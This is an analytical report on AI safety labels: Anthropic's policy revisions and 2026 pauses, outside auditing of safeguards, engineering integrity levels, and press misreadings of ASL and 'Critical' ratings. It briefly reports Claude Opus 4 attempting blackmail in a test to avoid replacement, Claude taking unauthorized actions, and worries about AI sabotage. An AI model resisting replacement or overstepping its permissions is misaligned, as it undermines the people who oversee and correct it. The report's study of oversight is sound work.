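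According to Williams and Freund, the old policy was supposed to specify protections for two levels beyond current capabilities, while the new one covers only the next. They also note that Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards. The company therefore mostly abandoned a plan to write rules, rather than rules already clear enough to apply.

They were more troubled by the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and pausing would have credibly warned everyone else. Anthropic would not create the same effect by reporting that a risk is unacceptable and then justifying the release anyway. Even so, their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an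 honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

People disagree about how much of a promise the earlier policy was. It had a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant defends past writing on if-then commitments by saying that it generally discussed such "escape clauses". Another cites a passage that promises to delay development "if needed" and finds it odd to assume an unstated exception for what other companies do. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

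One of Anthropic's reasons for the change also has little to do with levels. According to Williams and Freund, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to install very expensive safeguards or to pause, which gave it a reason not to make the declaration. A binding rule based on written arguments would likewise give the company a reason to write a favorable argument. Removing the consequences makes it easier for the company to be candid, but it also means that a candid answer has less effect.

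The sharpest criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. It had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement highlights the company's risk-taking and declares that Anthropic is not a safe AI lab. The complaint is about how Anthropic behaves, and bringing back numbered levels would not by itself answer it.

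### The threshold and the pauses of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds and announced that it had paused some releases and delayed some training. The available evidence does not show that the policy forced it to do either.

The threshold covered automated research, and Anthropic had revised it since February. Under the revised version, the company could meet it with a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that AI plausibly accounted for a substantial part of the increase. On November 2, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, adds that the company said it might rewrite the policy.

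Eight days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic stated in another filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The company judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself. Deciding early is sensible when test results lag behind the research that produced them, but outsiders cannot check the decision without the company's forecasts, some of which Anthropic kept private. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision on the company's news or policy pages.

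Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's own plan for automated research, including the work on security, logging and alignment tests. The plan does not include a pause. Many of its details are goals in a separate "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had already completed one of them in October by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The goal was to match or beat the combined efforts of the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws.

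The pauses became public on November 30, in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. There were at least two, with different causes:

- Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".
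- Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay.

Some news stories merged the two. Johnson applies the six weeks to the release. The headline of Nolan's article refers to a release, although the article describes a delay in training.

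Amodei calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral", but Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Amodei also wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic probably could not have shown such a lead. A similar duty applies when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures, but given his criticism of the industry, Amodei probably doesn't think this condition holds either.

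The pauses do show that a company can stop without a predefined level that triggers the pause. Anthropic judged its filters against what the next models would need, which is how a safety case should work, and it accepted a commercial cost. It had also paused some training earlier in the year after Claude took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Staff who were moved to security work at that time had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

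The evidence that the policy can constrain Anthropic would be stronger if a rule had stopped the company from releasing a model it wanted to release. In November, the company chose to pause, set the standard for resuming and kept the power to decide when it had met that standard. Amodei seems to accept that this is not enough for the industry. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the essay's proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would restore the if-then commitment, with someone other than the developer enforcing it.

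## Which label an outside overseer can check

A regulator, an insurer or a large customer may want to check a safety label without relying on the developer's word. They would need to check separately whether the safeguard exists, whether it works, and whether it is enough for the hazard. For example, the filter on the invented model Heron could run on every conversation and still miss most requests for weapon instructions. It could also catch nearly all of them and still be too weak, if the few it missed could cause a catastrophe.

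| Question | What an inspector needs | What a safeguard label adds | What a hazard label adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard exist? | Documents, plus inside access to confirm that the system matches them | A list of things to look for | Almost nothing |
| Does it work? | Test access, meaning permission to attack it | Sometimes a target, such as the attackers it should stop | The kind of misuse to attempt |
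| Is it enough for this hazard? | Test access to the model without its safeguards, plus inside access to unpublished evidence | The protection to judge | The danger to judge it against |

### Does the safeguard exist?

Safeguard labels are easier for an outside overseer to check than capability labels. If a developer says that a model runs under ASL-3, an inspector can ask for the rule on access to the weights and then for the access records. An inspector who hears only "High in biology" has to find the rule linking that rating to specific protections before knowing what to look for.

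An overseer who checks only documents can be misled. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had overlooked the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters for contractors' chats. An inspector who read the company's description of its filters and interviewed the staff could therefore have concluded that the filters were working. To find the gap, the inspector would have needed records of which conversations the filters had processed.

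Even with those records, an inspector could check the wrong conversations. If 0.1% of Heron's conversations skipped the filter, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 74% chance of missing every one that skipped it (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). The inspector would do better to list every route to the model, including staff and contractor accounts, and check some conversations from each.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic was to plan audits of its ASL-3 security. It expected auditors to check a sample of the controls, expert attackers to test the defences, and someone independent to validate its threat analysis. The July 2026 version provides for an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company wrote its reports on time without judging whether the safeguards were effective.

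When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. An outside inspector could confirm the delay by checking the dates, but would have to run the tests again to learn whether the missing techniques had hidden a dangerous ability.

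### Does it work?

Testing whether a safeguard works means trying to defeat it. OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is a good candidate for such a test because the company has published response times. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An inspector could stage a harmless break-in and time the response. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is a good reason to run this test, but the inspector would judge the result against the response times in the safeguard's description.

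If a safeguard label is defined by a result, the definition can also set the standard for passing a test. To test for RAND's SL3, for example, testers imitate a criminal gang and check whether the safeguards stop them. A label that only lists measures is less helpful, since a company can install all of them and still fail to stop such a gang.

Developers have run most of the tests so far themselves. Anthropic, for example, compared its automated search for ways around its biological weapons filters with bug bounties that it ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The company set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. The search beat the bounty hunters, but this measures the search more than the filters. It suggests that Anthropic will find more of the filters' weaknesses, but an overseer would still want to know how many remain and how quickly the company fixes them.

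### Is it enough for this hazard?

An inspector can't judge from a safeguard label alone whether a model's protections are sufficient. Even after confirming that Heron's filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, the inspector needs to know how much harm the hundredth could do. A hazard label gives an initial estimate, but the inspector will probably also want to test the model with its filters off, because the developer may have graded the hazard wrongly.

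In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It also drew on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey. An overseer with only the report might have rejected a correct conclusion or accepted it for bad reasons.

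When version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review, Anthropic must give reviewers the report with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require, and ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. This kind of review is better for judging adequacy than a checklist inspection, because the reviewers can say that the company's reasoning is wrong.

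### How engineers grade a protective function

Engineers use a safeguard label, the safety integrity level (SIL), that connects protection to need with arithmetic. It states how reliable a protective function must be, such as a valve that closes automatically if the pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. The levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. In the international standard IEC 61508, the level for a function that the plant needs no more than once a year depends on how likely the function is to fail when called on. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (61508 Association, 2024) lists these probabilities beside the corresponding reductions in risk.

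| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a plant would become dangerous 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and its owners will tolerate 0.00002 accidents a year, or one in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002 of the occasions when the plant needs it, which is level 3.

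At another plant, the dangerous event is ten times rarer, at 0.01 a year. The tolerable rate is also ten times lower, at 0.000002 a year, perhaps because there is now a town next to the plant. Dividing the tolerable rate by the event rate gives 0.000002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0002, so this valve also needs level 3. An accident near the town could be far worse, but you can't tell that from the level, which measures how much the valve has to reduce the risk.

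Severity enters the calculation through the tolerable rate. In an exercise from O'Reilly's *Answers to Examples*, a process fails 0.05 times a year and one failure in ten kills someone. If the tolerable rate of deaths is 0.00001 a year, the tolerable rate of failures is ten times that, or 0.0001. Dividing by 0.05 gives a tolerable failure probability of 0.002 for the protection, which is level 2. An inspector who is told only "level 2" can't redo this calculation or challenge its inputs.

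For simple hardware, engineers can also check whether a function reaches its level, using records of past failures. The 61508 Association gives example rates for dangerous faults that go undetected between tests. They are 2.1 per million hours for a valve assembly, 0.5 for a pressure sensor and about 0.02 for the electronics between them. If engineers test the parts once a year, a fault lasts half a year (4,380 hours) on average before they find it. The valve assembly alone would therefore be out of action about 0.9% of the time, which is level 2, and the whole chain about 1.1%, which is only level 1. Monthly tests would cut the figure for the chain to just under 0.1% and put the same equipment in level 3, so the level depends on the maintenance schedule as well as the equipment. These simplified calculations assume one of each part and tests that catch every fault.

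The same scale is demanding for AI. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 attempts fails with probability 0.01, at the border between levels 1 and 2. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.001, the start of level 3, testers would need to make about 3,000 realistic attempts and see the filter block every one. For the plant's 0.0002, they would need about 15,000. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent. That assumption suits a valve better than a filter, because an attacker who finds a way past a filter can use it again and tell other people. The filter's failure rate can then jump from nearly zero to nearly one overnight.

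### How engineers misuse the levels

Redmill's *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* collects misuses of these levels from around 2000. It doesn't measure how often each one occurs, so it is better evidence that experienced people make these mistakes than of how common the mistakes are.

A supplier asked for a level 3 system may mistakenly claim to have built one because it followed the development process that the standard recommends for that level. Nobody can confirm this claim for software by measurement, because testing long enough to establish a very low failure rate is impractical. Software also doesn't wear out, so all its faults are mistakes in specification or design. The standard therefore recommends more rigorous development at higher levels. As Redmill explains, good development gives some confidence in the product but doesn't prove that it reaches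 the target.

*Software SILs*, a newsletter article, finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate that the level implies. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular because people use a recommended process when they can't measure the failure rate, and may then be unable to measure whether the process worked. A company could make the same mistake with "ASL-3" by installing every protection on the list and concluding that it had stopped the attackers.

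Suppliers also attach levels to parts, as in "This is a SIL 3 pump". Redmill objects that safety depends on what the part does in a particular system. The valve assembly in the example above would be in the level 2 band by itself, but its chain only reaches level 1. Reusing a system that worked elsewhere at the same level can be dangerous for a similar reason. An air traffic control system that Redmill describes crashed during routine testing and took about an hour to reboot and recalibrate. Its buyers could not have predicted the recovery time from a low failure rate.

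Someone discussing IEC 61508 told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3". A different standard, used in British defence, does allow some such combinations, under strict rules about independence. Suppose two valves each fail on 0.005 of demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of demands, which looks like level 4. But if they shared a power supply that failed on 0.001 of demands, the pair could do no better than level 2. Two AI filters trained on the same examples might likewise miss the same attack.

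The standards also define levels differently. IEC 61508 bases them on the reduction in risk, while a guideline for car software bases them on how hard the car would be to control after a failure. The British defence standard uses both the severity and the likelihood of an accident. "Level 4" is therefore close to a hazard label in the car guideline but a safeguard label in IEC 61508, so readers can't interpret a level without knowing which standard it comes from.

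Redmill considers the levels a convenient shorthand that engineers could replace with the required failure rate, but doesn't want to abolish them. For a part with a claimed level, Redmill asks for something like a small safety case, covering how rigorously the supplier developed the part, who assessed it and how independent they were, the test results, and how the part has performed in use. An overseer could reasonably ask for the same kinds of evidence to support an AI label.

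### New contents under an old name

A label is also hard to check if its meaning changes between inspections. Anthropic has changed the contents of both its safeguard levels and its capability thresholds while keeping their names.

| Date | Name | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | ASL-3 standards | General criteria replaced many specific controls | To adapt safeguards as understanding improves |
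| May 2025 | ASL-3 security | The standard excluded more insiders | The few employees who could steal the weights barely affect the risk |
| April 2026 | Automated research threshold | AI must double the pace of progress; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold | Replacing world-leading expertise, where significant help for an expert-backed team had been enough | To match the intended threat better |
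| July 2026 | Automated research threshold | Large gains from AI do not count if overall progress is steady or slowing | The trend might simply continue |

The October 2024 change made the first of the three inspections harder. An inspector could previously ask whether Anthropic kept its records for 30 days, but now has to judge whether the company keeps them long enough to find and repair breaches. Anthropic also removed a promise to guard ASL-2 models against "distillation", in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers, because ASL-2 models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds. A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* noted that the old policy had been about "containment", which also covers a model copying itself out of the company, while the new one was only about security, though the critic said this had hardly applied at ASL-3.

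The May 2025 change looked smaller, but its timing was awkward because it took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In a footnote, Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have missed that it excluded employees with this kind of access.

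Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger that concerned it involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought a widely shared way around the filters was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For automated research, it worried mainly about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

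The reasoning about sabotage is persuasive, but the argument about theft is weaker, since a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic may have been right that this was unlikely. The timing fits either an honest correction, made when engineers finally had to apply the rule, or a company weakening a requirement it was about to miss. The published changelog doesn't show which it was.

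The thresholds deserve the same suspicion, because their wording can be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic's automated research threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Suppose AI tools let the company's researchers do twice as much work, but a chip shortage meant that models improved only 1.3 times as fast. On one reading of that wording, Anthropic would have met the threshold. In April, the company ruled out that reading, which it said it had never intended.

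Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools restored it to the old pace. Under the July revision, the threshold would not apply, even though the tools had doubled progress compared with a world without them. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The weapons threshold seems to have moved the most. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now meets it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model could significantly help a team of experts without being able to do that, so the new wording looks harder to meet, although Anthropic calls it a clarification.

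The ASL-3 rules, which define a level of protection, became more general, while Mowshowitz observes that the definitions of the capability thresholds became more specific. Anthropic could change both because it wrote the definitions of the labels it used. It still declared in November that it had met the automated research threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it reworded the definition only to avoid meeting it.

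OpenAI may change the requirements attached to a rating if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the situation has really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. A model could therefore keep its "High" rating while the protections required for that rating become weaker.

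An overseer can manage these changes by including the date in the label, as in "ASL-3 (May 2025)", and by grading a model against both the old and new wording. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping old versions online and publishing marked-up copies of many changes.

### Who gives the grade

The person who assigns a label may gain from making it higher or lower. US secrecy classification is the best-documented case of labels being set too high. At a congressional hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of classification decisions overclassified the information. J. William Leonard, then the head of ISOO, the federal office that oversees classification, thought the share was even higher. Neither estimate came from an audit, but both officials had reason to defend the system.

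The decisions of an appeals panel of officials from several agencies are firmer evidence. Since 1996, the panel has released more information from most of the documents it has decided on. People tend to appeal when they expect to win, so the share would probably be lower if the panel reviewed all documents.

Markings drift upward even though officials with significant doubt are supposed to choose the lower level. An employee who marks a document too low could be blamed for a leak, while one who marks it too high will rarely hear about it. A marking that is too high can also spread to many other documents, because staff usually carry over markings from an existing document or guide. For the 2016 fiscal year, agencies reported about 55 million of these "derivative" classification decisions and about 39,000 original ones.

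AI developers have nearly the opposite incentives from officials who classify documents, because a high grade creates work for the company that assigns it, while stamping a folder "Top Secret" puts no comparable burden on the official. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

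The people who judge whether a model is safe to release also have to answer for any delay. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided both whether a model was safely below a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI says an internal group of its leaders recommends the safeguards. A participant in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models". Another replied that the executive only approves or rejects a written case that the model is below the threshold. The written case helps because it leaves a record that others can challenge later, but the executive still decides whether it is convincing.

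Developers have some incentives to grade their AI systems higher. A developer that underrates a model that then causes a disaster would lose far more than a few weeks of training. Rapid progress also makes caution sensible. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A high rating can also advertise a model's abilities. For a company selling shares, disclosing a risk may be safer than omitting it, because investors could later hold the omission against the company. Zinner notes that Anthropic said it had met its automated research threshold in an amendment to its prospectus.

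The record so far doesn't show whether AI grades tend to drift up or down. OpenAI's decision to give Astra its highest rating shows that a developer will sometimes grade against its immediate interest. But the public sees the high ratings that companies announce and has no list of the ones they considered and rejected. AI also has no equivalent of the appeals panel for secret documents, which can overrule the agency that chose the grade.

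Anthropic gave outsiders a little more influence in April 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

A developer usually gains from a low hazard grade and a low required level of protection, since both mean less work, and from a high installed level, which reassures customers. These incentives suggest that an overseer with limited time should focus on checking claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that a safeguard is running everywhere it should. The overseer can mostly trust a developer's admission that its model is dangerous or that a filter is missing.

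## What the public and the press take each label to mean

Most people who come across a safety label on an AI system will see it in a headline or on a product page, without the policy that defines it, and will have to guess what it means. The invented model Heron can illustrate the wrong guesses they are likely to make.

| Label on Heron | Likely misreading | Why the misreading may be false |
|---|---|---|
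| "Level 3" (safeguard label) | Heron is more dangerous than a level-2 model | The company may only have been unable to rule out a danger |
| "Level 3" | Heron is safe | Nobody may have tested level 3 against determined attackers |
| "Level 3" | The level-3 protections are in place | The label may state only what a rule requires |
| "High in biology" (hazard label) | Heron is likely to cause harm as released | The rating leaves out the safeguards |
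| "High in biology" | The company may not release Heron | The rules may allow release with strong enough safeguards |
| "High in biology" | Heron is a brilliant biologist | The rating may be a precaution |

Some of these mistakes make people too worried, and others make them too relaxed. Those that cause worry are easier to document because reporters write about danger. But a hospital manager who mistakes "Level 3" for a certificate of safety leaves no public record of the error.

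### AI Safety Levels read as grades of danger

Anthropic used its AI Safety Levels for both models and safeguards until October 2024, when it limited them to safeguards. A writer could correctly describe ASL-3 as a class of dangerous model in 2023, but that description was out of date by 2025.

Anthropic made the change easy to miss. In its October 2024 announcement, it defined the levels as "graduated sets of safety and security measures", but in the next sentence it still tied ASL-1 to weak models such as chess-playing bots. The chess bot is the most memorable part of the passage and makes the levels look like a ranking of models, though Anthropic may have meant only that such models need little protection. Further down, it wrote more carefully that all its models "operate under ASL-2 Standards".

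The old usage reappeared in May 2025, when Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that it could not clearly rule out "ASL-3 risks" for its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy defined ASL-3 safeguards, so the phrase presumably meant the risks that call for those safeguards, but a reader could understandably conclude that ASL-3 was a level of risk.

Researchers have made the same mistake. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) described the levels as a scale of "safety criticality" from ASL-1 to ASL-5, with current systems at ASL-2. The paper came out in February 2025, four months after the change, but quoted an older definition, in which ASL-2 referred to systems with "early signs of dangerous capabilities".

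Barrett and colleagues wanted to know how confident a developer should be in a safety case, and argued that more critical systems need more confidence. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigour each grade of risk requires. AI has no such standard, so they used Anthropic's levels to judge how critical current systems were.

A system's place on such a scale can greatly affect the work involved. Barrett and colleagues calculate that, for a fragment of a safety case with seven components, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). If 80% were enough for a less critical system, each component would need only about 97%.

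Barrett and colleagues' example was a safety case about cyberattacks, but Anthropic's 2024 policy left undecided which safeguards a model with dangerous cyber abilities would need. A model could have become very good at hacking without any rule moving it from ASL-2 to ASL-3, so "ASL-2" was poor evidence that a system posed little danger in cybersecurity. Barrett and colleagues may still have been right about the models of early 2025, but they needed other evidence.

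The press first had real occasion to explain ASL-3 in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it classified it as "Level 3" on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'", and had added safety measures as a result. Under the policy then in force, the label "Level 3" applied to the extra measures themselves, and Anthropic had adopted them without knowing whether the model had crossed the threshold. Readers of the article would have thought Anthropic had determined that the model had crossed it.

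The Axios headline was about Opus 4's ability to deceive and blackmail, and the article described a test in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Axios explained that the Level 3 ranking was largely about weapons, but a hurried reader could take it as a mark for bad behavior. The article also reported that Anthropic's executives insisted the model was safe after their fixes. Readers of the same article could therefore conclude either that Level 3 meant "significantly higher risk" or that Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

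Other journalists reported this accurately. NBC DFW, a local news site in Texas, wrote that Anthropic had activated tighter controls as a precaution and had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark that would require them. The report stayed close to the company's announcement and used a full sentence for the explanation, which would not fit in a headline.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* could also suggest that the safeguards were running everywhere. The filters for contractors' chats had a gap for eleven months, so people who took "ASL-3" as proof that the protections were installed were wrong during that time.

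### From "High" capability to "high" risk

OpenAI has the opposite problem, because its label grades what a model could do and reporters treat it as a grade of risk. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) said that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "High" cybersecurity capability. A model at that level could develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. Much of the post described the safeguards OpenAI was building for such models.

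Several news organizations covered the post, including Axios, which had received it early. Reuters' *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk* (2025) used the word "risk" in its headline, as did Coulton's short Bloomberg item, *OpenAI* (2025). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator warns of cybersecurity vulnerabilities in newer AI models* covered the news for lawyers.

| Who | What they wrote about the new models |
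|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each "could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability" |
| Axios | They are "likely to pose a 'high' risk" |
| Reuters | They "could pose a 'high' cybersecurity risk" |
| Coulton | OpenAI assumes they "can pose a 'high' risk" |
| ABA Journal | They "could be at risk for cybersecurity breaches" |

Axios referred to risk where OpenAI had referred to capability, and it presented OpenAI's planning assumption as a prediction, although it quoted the original sentence further down. OpenAI had warned that its models might help people break into other systems, but the ABA Journal instead told its readers that someone might break into ChatGPT.

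The two warnings call for different responses. A law firm that believes ChatGPT is easy to hack might tell its staff to stop using it. A firm that understands the capability warning would update its own software, since attackers may soon have better tools whether or not the firm uses ChatGPT.

The error also appeared in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The monitor sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. It classified the story as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm, but the page's title was *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025).

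OpenAI is partly to blame for reporters' use of "high risk". It used the word "risks" in the first sentence of its post, which also announced a "Frontier Risk Council". Its framework had also graded risk until April 2025, so a reporter who remembered the older version would have had good reason to write "high risk". The news reports aren't independent evidence of how readers understand the label, since reporters may have followed one another or repeated what OpenAI's staff told them.

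The two meanings appeared together again in September 2026, when OpenAI rated its model Astra. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, Fried (2026) wrote for Axios that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold, and later that it represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI had written in its announcement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That claim could be wrong, but readers who take "Critical" to mean the risk that remains after safeguards will not notice that OpenAI made it.

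Judging the remaining risk requires different figures. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which has the lower rating of High, refused 59%. Astra complied about a fifth as often (8.5% against 41%). This doesn't prove that Astra is the safer product, because one success with a more capable model could do more damage, and refusals are only one layer of protection. The order of the ratings doesn't show which product is safer either.

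### "Critical" as a ban

In its December 2025 article, Axios described "critical" as the level at which models are "unsafe to be released publicly". But the framework OpenAI had used since April let the company release a Critical model if its safeguards were strong enough.

Nine months later, OpenAI released one. Under the framework, the rating set a condition for release, which OpenAI said it had met. But the full headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, includes the words "releases it anyway". "Anyway" suggests that the rating should have stopped the release and that OpenAI had overridden its own warning. A critic could reasonably doubt that OpenAI met the condition, particularly since OpenAI judged the matter itself, but that is a dispute about the quality of the safeguards.

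Reading the "critical" rating as a ban is an understandable mistake. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework ruled out releasing a "critical" model, and the 2025 version required a halt in development until the company had specified suitable safeguards. The rating also looked like a ban when OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra in August 2026, but the company could lift the restriction itself once it was satisfied.

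The mistake can also make people too relaxed. A company that believes OpenAI never releases Critical models will assume that any model it can buy is below that level. It might then give an AI agent wide access to its network without asking what the agent could do there.

### A warning that sells

A high capability rating can also serve as an advertisement. The full headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Astra the company's "first Critical-rated cybersecurity model". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Next to "AGI era", "Critical-rated" sounds like an honor, and someone new to the scheme could take "cybersecurity model" to mean a product that protects computers.

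In the Fortune article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Forlini (2026) correctly described "critical" as a capability threshold. Forlini also reported that Astra had "demonstrated its hacking chops" in tests, and that OpenAI saw sales of its models for defence against cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue. The ability that earned the rating gives customers a reason to buy the model if they want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

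Readers who take a Critical rating in cybersecurity as praise are partly right, because a model that deserves the rating is very good at finding security flaws. Their mistake is to treat the rating as a measure of general quality, or to overlook the warning that comes with it.

AI companies know that warnings about their models can help sell them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos and described how dangerous it could be to computer security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. His accusation was about a warning and did not depend on a label. Five months later, OpenAI announced its own Critical rating, and anyone could have made the same complaint about it.

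A safeguard label is less useful for marketing than a capability label, since few customers will admire a model for requiring safeguards. But it can still be read as praise. Axios used the name of a set of safeguards as a compliment when it wrote that Claude Opus 4 was "so powerful" that it belonged at Level 3.

### Legal classes of drugs

People can still misread some labels that have been in use for decades. UK law sorts illegal drugs into classes A, B and C, which determine the maximum penalties for possessing or selling them. The classes grade legal control, much as a safeguard label grades protection, but people can easily take them as a ranking of how harmful the drugs are.

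To compare the classes with actual harm, *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reported a one-day workshop in which a committee of drug experts scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user and seven covered harm to other people. The experts gave each drug up to 100 points on each criterion and weighted the criteria by importance.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total | UK legal class |
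|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | None |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | A |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | A |

Nutt and colleagues concluded that their findings on drug harms "correlate poorly" with the UK's drug classification, which "is not based simply on considerations of harm". The drug they ranked most harmful had no legal class. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, based on the judgements of German addiction specialists, found a similar mismatch and cited others from several countries.

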